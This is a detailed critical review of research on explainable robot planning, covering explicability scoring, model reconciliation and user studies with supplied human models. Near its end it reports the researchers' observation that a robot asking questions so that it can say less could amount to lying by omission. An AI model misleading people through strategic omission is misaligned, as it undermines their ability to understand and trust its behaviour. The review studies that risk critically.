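1. Kulkarni and colleagues generated 40 plans for 16 driving problems from the car's own model, including both explicable and inexplicable behaviour.
2. The same 20 drivers who answered the questionnaire marked each action in a plan as explicable (1) or not (0). A plan's score is the average of its marks. Nineteen people rated eight plans and one rated seven, which gave 159 scores, or about four per plan.
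3. For each plan, a program found the closest of the optimal plans in the human model and recorded the three distances to it.
4. A regression then learned to predict the score from the three distances.

In the delivery experiment, two people rated each plan, for a total of 40 scores. (Kulkarni and colleagues mention 20 plans for each of 13 problems, but 40 scores from two raters per plan implies only 20 plans altogether.)

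They tried several kinds of regression and compared them by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for:

| Method | R², car | R², delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.50 | not reported |
| Ridge regression (a variant of linear regression) | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.75 |

They chose the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and say that it predicts explicability "with a high accuracy". But they report its R² as a result of the training process and don't mention testing it on ratings held out from training. The figures of 0.90 and 0.75 therefore probably measure how well the forest reproduces the scores it was trained on. With only 40 or 20 plans, a random forest can come close to memorising the scores even if they are barely related to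 the distances.

The much lower figure for linear regression is better evidence. A formula with four adjustable numbers can't store the ratings of 40 plans, and three irrelevant distances would typically produce an R² below 0.1. An R² of 0.50 therefore suggests that people's ratings depend on how far a plan is from the plans the human model predicts. But the raters were the people whose votes had produced the model, so it might not fit other drivers as well.

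If the random forest's 0.90 refers to the individual scores, it limits how much people can have disagreed about the same plan. The forest predicts the same score for everyone who rated a given plan, because each plan has only one set of distances. A regression on those distances can't account for disagreement among these raters, so that disagreement can make up at most a tenth of the variation in scores. The drivers seem to have agreed more about which plans looked odd than about the rules of good driving.

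The planner uses the regression's predictions to guide its search for new plans. A plan's score may rise or fall as the plan grows. For example, a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its left indicator has a perfect score until the last step. The planner therefore can't stop at the first plan that reaches the goal, and keeps looking for plans with better predicted scores up to a cost limit.

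### Tests against the lowest-cost plans

For the car, ten people rated plans for 13 test problems. On average, they gave the explicable plan a higher score than the cost-optimal plan in all 13. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven problems. In the other six, the two plans had the same cost, so an ordinary cost-minimizing planner could have returned either.

Nine people rated the delivery robot's plans for eight new problems, with pictures of the intermediate steps. The explicable plans again scored higher, but all of them were less efficient because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices. Plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices scored lowest.

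Thirteen out of thirteen is unlikely to be luck, and these tests are good evidence that a planner can make its behaviour more acceptable by accounting for people's expectations. They are much weaker evidence that the supplied human model is right, because the only alternative was a plan that ignored expectations. Almost any human model that discouraged putting coffee next to a laptop would have passed the delivery test. The observers might have thought that the robot was clumsy, that its tray held only one thing at a time, or that nobody should ever carry drinks and electronics together. Each belief requires a different planning model, but all three favour separate trips.

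Testing the human model itself would require comparing it with a different one. The designer could write a second model with, say, the opposite answer to question 8, generate explicable plans from both, and ask people to rate them. Kulkarni and colleagues could also use the existing ratings, recomputing the three distances with one questionnaire answer reversed at a time and checking whether the linear regression then fitted the scores better or worse. This could also help to settle which answer to question 8 the participants really gave.

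### Changing the surroundings to suit the human model

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) considers a different response to the same problem, in which the robot's owner changes the place where it works instead of having the robot change or explain its plan. In the main example, customers in a restaurant expect a robot waiter to drive between two tables, but it can only go around them. Putting barriers in the gap makes the longer route look sensible.

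They take the human model as given. Their program chooses the changes that minimise a weighted sum of the inexplicability of the robot's plans, the cost of the changes and the cost of the plans. In the restaurant it could put up any combination of six barriers. It chose none when the robot would serve a customer only once, and two when the robot might serve the same customers up to ten times.

The main experiments use three competition domains, with 20 design problems in each. In every domain, the robot model is the original and the human model contains a planted misconception. The table gives averages for tasks that the robot performs once.

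| Domain | People think that | Permitted changes | Inexplicability | Robot's plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | the robot can pick up several blocks at once | the robot must pick a block up from the table before stacking it | 14.1 → 2.2 | 8.7 → 9.5 |
| Grid | the robot can move diagonally | no diagonal moves in certain places | 3,572 → 1,455 | 24.8 → 24.8 |
| Driverlog | loading and unloading a truck doesn't depend on where its driver is | the driver must get out before loading or unloading | 2.3 → 1.6 | 8.5 → 9.2 |

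In each row, the permitted changes all address the planted mistake, so the program couldn't choose an irrelevant one. Kulkarni and colleagues say that in practice a change may just mean telling people about the new rule. In Grid, this amounts to deleting the false belief from the human model, so the robot's plans cost the same as before. The design of the experiment therefore ensures that inexplicability falls in all three domains. The increases in plan cost are more informative because they show that a rule introduced for the observers' benefit can also constrain the robot.

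The study had no participants, so the inexplicability scores come entirely from the human model. The score is e^d, where d is the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the best plan in the human model. A fully expected plan scores 1, a plan with one extra action scores 2.7, and a plan with ten extra actions scores about 22,000. This explains the huge scores for Grid, where a few long detours probably dominate the average. An experiment with people would be needed to test whether ten extra actions annoy them thousands of times as much as one.

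The study also assumes that observers get used to odd behaviour. Each time the robot repeats a task, its inexplicability counts for 90% of what it did the time before. The total therefore cannot exceed ten times the initial score, while the robot must carry out any extra actions every time. As a result, the program recommends no changes in a Driverlog problem with 50 repetitions. If inexplicability fell by only 1% per repetition, the limit would be a hundred times the initial score and the recommendation might change. The designer supplies this rate, like the human model, and it affects the recommendation just as directly.

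The restaurant barriers are the most convincing part of the study, because their effect depends least on the details of the human model. Anyone who can see a barrier will stop expecting the robot to drive through it, whatever they believed about the robot before.

### Updated robots and out-of-date observers

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also wrote misconceptions into two competition domains in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the published version of their work on choosing a plan and an explanation together. In both domains, the story is about robots that have gained new abilities. They tested the same method with people in a search-and-rescue task.

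The Mars rover can now carry all its rock and soil samples at once, so the designers removed the requirement for an empty store from its sampling actions. The observer is a Martian who learned an older, extremely cautious model by spying on the rover. The Martian thinks collecting a rock sample also requires collecting a soil sample, and that the rover must send data about both before it can take a picture. The rover needs one action to photograph something visible from where it stands, but the Martian expects six.

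In the other domain, a robot bartender has learned to work with one hand. The onlookers still think it needs a free hand to fill a glass or use a shaker, as in the standard competition domain. The human model is the original file and the robot model is the altered copy, which reverses the usual arrangement.

After a robot is updated, the previous version of its planning model could serve as the human model. The company that updates the robot still has that version, and people who worked with the robot before the update probably learned something close to it. This is a better basis for a human model than guesswork, although it assumes that people understood the old version correctly.

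Chakraborti and colleagues varied the number of differences between the two models and recorded how many items the program had to explain in three problems from each domain:

| Domain | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 5, 2 | 3, 6, 3 |
| Barman | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 5 | 6, 6, 6 |

### Authored mistakes and random deletions

With ten differences, the Rover explanations have three to six items. In the 2017 benchmark, which deleted ten items from the Rover domain at random, they had one or two. The problems and programs differ, but the newer program can also switch to a plan that needs less explaining, which should make its explanations shorter. A likely reason for the gap is that an author who invents a mistake picks one that will matter, not one about something the rover never does. Authored mistakes therefore probably overstate how much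 of a person's ignorance needs correcting, and random deletions can understate it.

The advantages of authored mistakes are that people could plausibly hold them and that they can include false beliefs, which deletion can't produce. For example, the onlookers believe that the bartender needs a free hand, an extra precondition that the program has to remove from the human model.

However, there are few of these models, and they seem too simple. The 2020 study has one misconception per domain, and in all three the person overestimates the robot. This conveniently keeps the inexplicability score finite, because the score would be infinite for a plan that fails in the human model, and a person who only overestimates the robot will never think that its plan fails. The onlookers in the bar, by contrast, only underestimate the robot. Real observers probably make both kinds of mistake at once, as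 some of the randomly altered models do.

The car questionnaire avoids some of this tidiness because the designer didn't control the answers. A designer working alone would have had little reason to expect that 11 out of 20 drivers would reject an automatic signal when the car starts to swerve, or that they would split the same way over emergency vehicles. But the designer still chose the eight questions, all about road etiquette. None covers what the car can see or how sharply it can steer, although the paper opens with a passenger who misjudges those abilities.

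## User studies in which participants are given the human model

The car questionnaire built a model from people's views, but in most experiments on how people respond to explanations, the experimenters choose a human model and give it to the participants. They present it as a map, a list of facts, or an introduction with some facts missing. If the instructions work, the model matches what the participants believe, and the experimenters don't have to estimate it.

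In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, two studies of a mock search-and-rescue mission. They write that they "focus only on known models" and refer readers elsewhere for learned ones. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has the old one. The maps can differ in which paths are blocked by rubble, so the two planning models differ only in their starting states.

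### Explaining a plan to a teammate with a faulty map

In Study 1, 22 students played the robot. Each saw the true map, with a plan drawn on it, beside their teammate's map. They explained twelve plans by marking changes on the teammate's map. Twelve of the students had to make sure each plan was correct and optimal on the updated map. The other ten had the same instructions but were also asked to use as little information as they thought necessary.

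Most explanations listed every difference between the maps (model patch explanations) unless participants were asked to be brief, in which case most were minimally complete explanations (MCEs). The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details in both conditions. They suggest that people didn't do so unprompted because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The MCEs are less surprising given the instructions, which come close to defining an MCE by asking participants to make the plan optimal in the teammate's updated model with as little information as possible. The result shows that untrained people can find such explanations when they have both models in front of them, but it is little evidence of whether they would choose to give them.

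The instructions also determined the form of the explanations. In the version published in 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues state that they primed participants to annotate changes in the map, and Sreedharan and colleagues repeat this in their 2021 article. They explain that the work they were evaluating takes model differences as the starting point of an explanation, so they started there too and asked how useful the different kinds of explanation were. Participants could still write additional comments, and afterwards rated whether map updates had been necessary and sufficient.

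This is a fair reason if the aim is to compare MCEs with longer explanations. But both versions also say that the study looks at whether people would "naturally" explain in this way, and priming makes that impossible to tell. The ratings have the same problem. Most participants agreed that map updates were necessary, but the experimenters had just asked them to explain twelve plans with map updates. Participants were less confident that the updates were sufficient, and many of those not asked to be brief added explanations in their own words. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites the map studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a "natural and effective approach". Study 1 provides little evidence that the approach is natural, and it didn't test whether it is effective, because no teammate received the explanations.

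The participants also knew their teammate's model, as the robot is assumed to under the known-model assumption. They could see exactly what the teammate's map contained, so they never had to work out what the teammate believed.

### Judging the robot's plans

In Study 2, 27 participants played the commander and saw the same twelve maps. The experimenters told them that their map might differ from the robot's. The robot's plan appeared as a path on the map, and the participant had to decide whether it was optimal or merely satisficing (good enough to reach the goal, but not the best). They could ask for an explanation first, or pass and go on to the next map. The scoring was:

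| Choice | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | +50 |
| Wrong verdict | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that the robot can't carry out | −400 |

The last penalty was only a deterrent, since every plan in the set could be carried out. Every participant received $10, and those who scored at least 240 earned a bonus of $3 to $10.

On six of the maps, the robot always presented its own optimal plan. On the others, some participants saw an explicable plan, which was optimal on their own map, or a compromise between that plan and the robot's optimal one. Participants who asked about the robot's optimal plan received an MCE, a plan patch explanation (PPE) or a model patch explanation, chosen at random. Those who asked about a compromise plan received a shorter explanation, and those who asked about an explicable plan received an empty one.

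The great majority of participants who asked for an explanation reached the right verdict on the robot's plan. The most informative cases are the maps (four or five, since the researchers give both numbers) on which the PPE shows that the plan will work but seems to leave a shorter route open. The plan is in fact optimal, but someone reasoning from the partly corrected map should call it satisficing, so the researchers count that as the right answer. Most participants gave that answer, and people who received a complete explanation generally recognised the plans as optimal. This is good evidence that people can use model updates and notice what an update leaves unexplained.

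Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot grew during the study. The study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so some of that increase may have come from seeing the robot's plans succeed.

### How handing over a map secures the premise

The program computes its explanations from the supplied human model, which the participant sees as a map on the screen. The experimenters know what the map contains without asking the participant. The explanation appears as a set of changes to that map, so the interface also adds the new items to the old model.

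This lets the study isolate the question of whether people can judge a plan correctly once they have the right updates. It can't show that a robot would know which updates a commander needs, because the game's designers supplied the robot's knowledge of the commander.

The 2019 paper concedes that having the models available "may be a strong assumption in some cases", but defends it with the example of search and rescue, where teams start from a shared blueprint. A footnote says that the evaluation has the same limitations as the original work, but that the experiment remains valid because later methods relax the assumptions without affecting the output of model reconciliation. This argument is reasonable if the experiment is meant to test whether people understand the explanations. But a robot that is unsure what a person believes might choose a different explanation, and the experiment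 doesn't test that choice.

A map is also an unusually easy model to give participants. Chakraborti and colleagues chose it partly because people without expertise can picture it. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022) found that users on average understood model reconciliation explanations better from a visual display than from text, so the visual format may have contributed to the good results.

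The maps also differ only in facts about the building, not in what actions require or do. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues found that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions (*Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, 2019). Results for explanations about rubble may therefore not carry over to explanations such as "tucking lowers the torso".

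In the map study, the interface changes only the corridor the robot mentions, but people updating their own beliefs may change more than that. In an experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants received an explanation for an inconsistency in what they had been told, then described how they would revise their information. They usually changed more than one belief. A commander who hears about one blocked corridor, for example, might conclude that the whole wing has collapsed.

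### Requests that the theory doesn't predict

In theory, a commander has no reason to question a plan that is optimal on the commander's own map. Participants nevertheless asked for an explanation of such plans about a third of the time. The 2018 version reports 40 of these cases, so the figure rests on roughly 13 requests. (It also reports 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining and 25 with a compromise plan. These can't all be separate judgements, since 27 people with twelve maps each make only 324.)

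Chakraborti and colleagues offer two reasons. The game encouraged caution, which they intended because mistakes in a real rescue have serious consequences. People also aren't perfect planners, so they may not see that a plan is the best one on their map.

The scoring makes the first reason plausible. A wrong verdict is 70 points worse than a right one, while asking for an explanation takes off 5. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right verdict by more than about 7 percentage points. Because of the 400-point penalty, it is also worthwhile for a participant who suspects, with a probability of just over 1%, that the plan is impossible. A participant who asked about every map and got every verdict right would score 540, exactly enough for the top bonus.

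A third possible reason is that participants doubted their map, because the experimenters had warned them it might be wrong. A sensible participant would treat the map as a best guess, and might agree that the plan is optimal on it but still want to know whether the map is right. This bears directly on the known-model assumption, because the supplied human model contains a single definite map and can't represent that doubt. The program returned an empty explanation for these requests, although "your map is correct along this route" might have been a useful answer.

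In the 2018 version, participants also fall into two clusters, one of which asks for explanations of odd-looking plans much more readily than the other. The researchers interpret this as a difference in attitudes to risk, but it could equally reflect how much each person trusted the map.

The opposite discrepancy is larger. When the robot's plan was suboptimal on the participant's map, the participant didn't ask for an explanation about 40% of the time. Cautious scoring can't explain this, since it should have produced more requests. The 2019 and 2021 versions attribute it mainly to people's limited ability to plan, and find no sign that requests declined as trust grew. But a participant might also see the shorter route, assume that rubble now blocks it, and accept the robot's plan rather than lose 5 points for an explanation.

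The 2021 article comes close to this second possibility when it explains why its main analysis covers only participants who asked. Those who didn't, it says, "may be operating off of a model different from the presented one", in which case their results wouldn't meet the requirements of model reconciliation. The researchers thus recognise that participants who are given a map may not adopt it as their model.

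However, asking for an explanation is a weak sign that somebody holds the intended model. Participants asked about 60% of the time when the plan looked suboptimal on their map, which is when the theory predicts a request, and about 33% of the time when it looked optimal. Restricting the analysis to people who asked will have kept some who doubted their map and excluded some who believed it but planned badly. The high rate of correct verdicts applies only to those who asked.

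### Facts that people left out and comparisons they added

A few explanations in Study 1 didn't fit any of the standard kinds. Some participants left out facts that the teammate could learn by watching the robot. For example, if the teammate's map shows rubble in a corridor but the robot drives down that corridor, the teammate can work out that it is clear. Chakraborti and colleagues note that leaving out such facts would shorten explanations of plans the robot has already carried out, and that their algorithms don't allow for it.

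The same applies to Fetch. A person who knows about the crouching requirement, but not that tucking lowers the torso, can infer the missing effect when they see Fetch tuck its arm and drive off safely. A person who thinks the tuck is unnecessary learns less from watching, because the plan would also succeed in their model. Seeing a plan succeed can correct the belief that it won't work, but it is less likely to show that a shorter plan would have failed.

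The person's model changes even when the robot says nothing, which is a difficulty for the known-model assumption. A supplied model that was accurate at the start of the plan could be out of date by the third action.

People can also fill gaps in the explanation itself. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) showed participants a warehouse robot that takes a detour to a station because it is carrying a fragile box. A program trained on their reactions predicted that one message, "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1", would be enough to make the detour seem reasonable. The minimally complete explanation (MCE) also includes the fact that this box is fragile, but people could apparently work that out from the detour.

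Other participants in Study 1 explained more than the theory requires, comparing the robot's plan with particular alternatives and stating the cost of each. Once the map is correct, these comparisons add no new information because the teammate could calculate them, but the participants who included them seem to have doubted that the teammate would. Study 2 seems to justify that doubt, if the researchers are right that people often failed to ask because they couldn't find the better route.

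### A rover with some rules left out

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that splits an explanation into parts and gives each part shortly before the actions it concerns, to reduce the mental effort of following it. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover that collected samples and took pictures. The experimenters created the human model by deliberately leaving two facts out of the participants' introduction to the task: the rover has limited storage and memory, and it must calibrate its camera for each target before taking a picture.

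The supplied human model lacks these rules, which amounts to assuming that participants who haven't been told a rule believe it doesn't exist. This assumption is doubtful for some of the rules. Most people know that electronic devices have limited memory, and anyone interested in photography might guess that a camera on Mars needs calibrating. If a participant already knows one of the missing rules, an MCE computed from the supplied model can fail.

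Participants watched a plan of 30 actions, two of which the experimenters had inserted at random, and marked each action as questionable or not. They also solved spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding. The experimenters recruited 150 people, 30 for each of five ways of explaining, and kept 94 after removing those who failed to identify the two random actions.

| Explanation | Actions questioned, on average | Accuracy |
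|---|---|---|
| MCE split up at random | 8.8 | 75% |
| MCE given all at once | 7.3 | 80% |
| Three versions of the timed method | 4.9–5.3 | 85–87% |

The timed explanations did better on both measures, and participants found the task less taxing. Splitting an MCE at random made performance worse, so the advantage didn't come just from giving information in small pieces. These comparisons don't depend much on whether the human model was right, since all participants got the same introduction.

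The absolute numbers give the supplied model less support. After an MCE, everything in the plan except the two random actions should have been optimal in the participant's updated model, so participants should have questioned only those two. On average, they questioned at least five more. They may have lost track of the plan while solving the puzzles, marked extra actions because their task was to look for questionable ones, or had expectations about rovers that the supplied model didn't contain. The study reports no test of what participants believed before the explanations began, so its results don't show which of these reasons apply.

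Spotting the random actions shows that a participant paid attention to the plan, but it is not a substitute, because a participant could spot both and still have known about the camera from the start. Spotting them is also part of the accuracy the study measures, so excluding participants who failed to do so raises the scores as well as removing careless answers.

### The order of facts in an escape

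In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) studied the order in which an explainer should reveal facts. In one task, participants helped a person trapped in an office building after an earthquake by telling them about fires, power cuts and other changes one at a time. A program learned from some of the participants which order people prefer, and its choice matched 23 of 27 responses in new scenarios.

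The participants were the explainers, so the human model described an imaginary person who knew the usual way out. The experimenters screened participants with a question that checked whether they understood the task and removed anyone who took more than three minutes, which left 93 of 122 people.

Another task was set in a damaged nuclear plant, where some of seven marked locations might be dangerous. Before the explainers began, the experimenters asked them which path the person inside would take if none of the locations were dangerous. The experimenters used the answers in deciding which data to keep, and 21 of 35 participants remained. The question does check the human model, since explainers who answered it wrongly had a different idea of what the person inside would expect. However, that person was fictional, so the question checks only what the explainers imagined.

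New participants then played the person inside and had to find a safe path after hearing about the dangers in one of three orders. The paper reports that a comprehension question and a four-minute limit reduced this group from 163 to 87.

| Order of the facts | Found the correct path |
|---|---|
| Learned from the explainers | 26 of 27 (96%) |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (67%) |

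The difference between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance, although participants also reported less effort with the learned order. The groups were also unequal in size. If they started out equal, the researchers removed far more people from some than from others, and the remaining participants may not be comparable across groups.

Zakershahrak and colleagues conclude that people revise their plans after each new fact instead of waiting for the whole explanation. They infer this mainly from how explainers ordered the facts, which changes the expected plan gradually. Asking the person receiving the explanation for their intended path after each fact would have tested this directly.

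### What a check before the explanation would add

The experiments differ in how they give people a model and in what they check:

| Task | What participants received | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, judging plans | A map that might be wrong | None before the explanation |
| Mars rover | An introduction without some of the rules | Spotting two random actions |
| Nuclear plant, explainers | A description of the plant and its possible dangers | The path a person would take if there were no danger |
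| Nuclear plant, person inside | Dangers, one at a time | Understanding of the task |
| Warehouse | Four facts and an example | A short pre-test on the facts |

The warehouse study by Sreedharan and colleagues was the most deliberate attempt to give participants a particular mental model. To give all 45 participants "similar mental models at the start", the experimenters told them that the robot can't pass through racks, that it goes to the station when its battery is low, that a green sign means a full battery, and that it should take the shortest route. Participants then reviewed these facts in a pre-test.

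The robot had a full battery, so anyone who believed the four facts should have found its detour strange. Seven people did not in the first run, before any explanation, and the researchers removed their data. So at least 16% of participants didn't react as the installed model predicts, even after instructions and a pre-test. The researchers expect this share to be lower among experts or people who care about the robot's success, which they could test by asking such people the same questions. Removing the seven makes the participants look more consistent with the model than they were.

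A more informative check would separate what participants believe from how well they plan. Suppose the participant's map in the search-and-rescue game shows a short corridor as open, but rubble blocks it, so the robot takes a longer one. Before showing the robot's plan, the experimenters could ask participants to draw the route they expect and say whether they think the short corridor is open.

| Route drawn | Short corridor | Likely reason |
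|---|---|---|
| Short | Open | Believes the map and plans well on it |
| Long | Open | Believes the map but misses the better route |
| Long | Probably blocked | Doubts the map |

Only the person in the first row matches the supplied model and the planning ability that the theory assumes. The other two would both accept the robot's route without asking for an explanation, so both would count towards the 40%, but for different reasons. If the question came up, the person who missed the short corridor would need help comparing routes, while the one who doubted the map would need only confirmation. The answers would also show whether people's requests for explanations follow from their actual beliefs, even where those differ from the map they received.

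The drawing alone wouldn't be enough, because two people can draw the same route while disagreeing about a corridor that neither of them uses. Asking directly whether the rover must calibrate its camera gives away the rule that the experimenters left out. An open question, such as what the rover has to do before taking a picture, would reveal less. The experimenters could also question a random half of the participants and see whether answering changed how people judged the plans.

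A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes an experiment in which the human and the robot each receive an incomplete model and correct each other in conversation. The experimenters would assess the person's final model by counting the edits needed to turn it into the true one. They would also compare the person's model before the conversation with the one the person was supposed to have received, using the same count, to measure how well the instructions had worked.

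## Experiments that loosen or drop the assumption

Even if nobody has checked what a person believes, a robot can prepare an explanation that works for several possible beliefs. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) do this in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* with an annotated model, where marking k items as possibly present gives 2^k candidate models. Each item can also have a probability. An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the candidates in which it makes the robot's plan optimal. An explanation with a robustness of 1 is called conformant, and it works whichever candidate is correct.

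In the Fetch robot example, the usual human model lacks a (moving requires a tucked hand), b (moving requires crouching) and c (tucking lowers the torso). If the designer marks b as uncertain, there are two candidate models, one with b and one without. Revealing a alone fails in the first, and revealing c alone fails in the second. Revealing a and c together works in both, as does revealing b and c. The explanation then has two items instead of one, but it no longer depends on a guess about whether the person knows b.

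### Testing two models instead of all of them

Ten uncertain items give 1,024 candidates, so testing each one separately soon becomes impractical. Sreedharan and colleagues test only the two extremes:

- The **most permissive model** has every possible add effect and starting fact, none of the possible preconditions or delete effects, and the smallest possible goal.
- The **least permissive model** has every possible precondition and delete effect, none of the possible add effects or starting facts, and the largest possible goal.

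A plan that is valid in the least permissive model is valid in every candidate. Any plan that is valid in some candidate is also valid in the most permissive model, so if that model has no plan with a lower cost than the robot's, no candidate does. The robot's plan is therefore optimal in every candidate if it is valid in the least permissive model and optimal in the most permissive one. The search is much like the one for a minimally complete explanation, except that each edit applies to both models.

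In the search-and-rescue example with sixteen candidates, a robot at point P1 has to collect data at P5. It is unsure what its commander believes about two paths, the robot's hands, and whether clearing rubble takes a hand. The search returns three updates: the robot can't use its hands, clearing a passage requires a usable hand, and the path from P1 to P9 isn't clear. The second is unnecessary because the commander already knew it. The third may be too, because the commander already thinks this path is unusable. The example describes that belief as wrong, but according to the explanation the path is closed, which would make the commander right.

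### Asking before explaining

Sreedharan and colleagues worry that redundant facts could annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot. They propose conditional explanations, in which the robot can ask about an uncertain item before deciding what to reveal. For example, Fetch could ask whether the person thinks moving requires crouching. If the person says yes, Fetch only needs to reveal c, and if the person says no, it only needs to reveal a. The person then answers one question and receives one fact, instead of receiving two facts.

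The method assumes that a question reveals the person's model without changing it. But in the paper's sample exchange, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed, which also tells the commander about the collapse. Similarly, if Fetch asks whether the person knows that the robot must crouch before moving, a person who says no learns b from the question. If Fetch then reveals a, the person knows a and b but not c, and the robot's plan seems impossible. An open question about what the robot must do before it moves would avoid this, but the answer would be harder for a program to interpret.

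Choosing the questions takes another search. Each question leads to two branches, and after an unhelpful answer the robot may have to give the whole conformant explanation anyway. An ordinary search for the lowest cost may therefore reject a question that could have ended the conversation at once. The researchers correct for this by discounting the costlier branch:

cost of a question's branches = lower cost + γ · higher cost, with γ between 0 and 1.

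A small γ favours questions that might lead to a very short explanation. The researchers note that a robot asking questions so that it can say less is exploiting gaps in the person's knowledge, which could count as lying by omission.

A third, "anytime" version is meant to be quick. It makes assumptions about the uncertain items as it searches, and asks the person to confirm them once it finds an explanation that works.

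### Tests with the truth on the list

In the larger set of tests in their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues used ten problems each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. They deleted five random items from the robot's model to make the simulated person's true model, a variation on the 2017 method. Then they moved three random items to the uncertain list, which gives eight equally likely candidate models. This procedure guarantees that the true model is among the candidates. Answers to the program's questions also come from the true model, so they are always correct.

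These are the average sizes per problem, computed from the published results:

| Domain | Conformant: items the robot was sure about | Conformant: all items | Conditional: questions | Conditional: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Logistics | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Rover | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Of the 112 items in the conformant explanations, 51 (46%) are about uncertain conditions, and the researchers count these as superfluous. In four problems, the robot reveals six items to a simulated person who lacks only five.

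Asking questions shortens the explanation in 17 of the 30 problems and never lengthens it. In two Rover problems, the conditional explanation is shorter even though it includes no questions, so the conformant explanation there can't have been the shortest. But if a question counts as much as a fact, the person has more to deal with in 19 problems and less in only four. Conditional explanations are an improvement only if people find answering a question easier than hearing something they already know, which can't be determined without human participants.

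The search for a conformant explanation took between 2 seconds and 29 minutes, while the anytime version always found its first solution within 30 seconds. A separate test compared the two-model method with a search that handles each candidate in turn:

| Candidate models | Each candidate in turn | Two extreme models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 s | 11.1 s |
| 4 | 41.7 s | 37.0 s |
| 8 | 195.8 s | 117.3 s |
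| 16 | 936.3 s | 291.9 s |

With sixteen candidates, the two-model method takes less than a third of the time. But sixteen candidates come from only four uncertain items, and almost five minutes is a long wait in a rescue.

The user study in the same article left out conformant and conditional explanations. The researchers argue that these have the same properties as the explanations they did test, and differ only in how the robot estimates the person's model. All of these explanations do guarantee that the plan will be optimal, but the tested ones contained only facts missing from the participant's map, whereas nearly half the items in the conformant explanations were superfluous. The study therefore can't show whether redundant facts annoy people, the concern that led to questions being introduced.

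### Where the candidates come from

An annotated model helps only if the designer knows which parts of the human's model are uncertain. If the designer doesn't list the belief that Fetch's gripper opens when the robot tucks its arm as a possible item, no candidate model will include it, and a conformant explanation can fail just as an ordinary one does.

One response is to list every possibility. The 2018 paper points out that an annotated model can represent a robot that knows only the names of the actions the person expects, by treating every fact as a possible precondition and effect of every action. For three actions and five facts, this gives 45 uncertain items and about 35 trillion candidates. The two-model test avoids checking each candidate. But in the most permissive model, crouching could deliver the block by itself, and the robot would have to deny this and many similar possibilities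 before its own plan was optimal. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly object in their 2019 paper on learned models that candidate sets may require either many questions or a lot of information.

The designer could instead learn the list from data, but the 2018 paper starts with an annotated model that has already been learned and leaves efficient learning methods to future work.

The same technique can produce one explanation for several people. Items in all their models count as known, and items in only some of them count as possible. This would help with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the three observers for whom a majority vote predicted a plan that nobody expected. Ana knows a, b and c, Ben knows only a, and Cleo knows only b. No item is common to all three models, so a, b and c are all uncertain, and the shortest conformant explanation is either a and c or b and c. Both work for everyone, but c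 alone would have been enough. Because the annotated model allows every combination of items, the explanation must also work for observers who don't exist, such as someone who knows c but neither a nor b, and this is why it needs the extra item.

The designer can also assume that the person holds a simplified version of the robot's model. The 2021 article describes human models made by projecting out some facts, that is, deleting them from the starting state, the goal and every action. If the designer projects out "hand-tucked" and "crouched", moving no longer requires preparation, and the person expects the three-step plan without a tuck. Restoring "hand-tucked" everywhere is enough to explain the robot's behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues add in their book that a simpler model can reduce the mental effort of following the explanation.

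This reasonably represents a newcomer who ignores details, but the human model is still derived from the robot's, which limits the mistakes it can contain. Abstraction removes a fact from every part of the model, so it can't represent a person who knows that moving requires crouching but not that tucking lowers the torso. It also can't include the false belief about the gripper. Every plan that works for the robot also works in the simplified model, so a person with this model may find a plan wasteful but never impossible.

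### Learning about the person from their objections

Ho and Tran do without a supplied human model. Their robot starts with its own model and finds out about the person's through a dialogue. They assume that the two share a vocabulary, that both are truthful and that neither misunderstands the other. The robot opens with its optimal plan and no explanation. The person then gives one of four replies:

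1. They agree that the plan is optimal.
2. They already know part of the explanation, and identify which part.
3. The plan can't work, and they name the step and the condition that fails.
4. They have a shorter plan, and describe it.

After the second reply, the robot permanently drops the redundant items. After the third, it looks up the failed condition in its own model. If the action doesn't have that precondition, the robot proposes removing it from the person's model. If it does, the person has presumably missed whatever makes the condition true, so the robot proposes an effect of an earlier action or a fact about the starting state. After the fourth reply, the robot checks its own model to see why the shorter plan would fail, then proposes the missing precondition or a correction to the effect or starting fact that makes the plan seem possible to the person. It keeps untried proposals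 in a queue and sends the shortest first.

This approach handles a person who already knows that Fetch must crouch, a case where an explanation based on the usual supplied model fails. The person objects that the robot can't move at the third step because it hasn't crouched. In the robot's own model, tucking also makes it crouch, so the robot tells the person this. The person accepts, having heard only the fact they needed.

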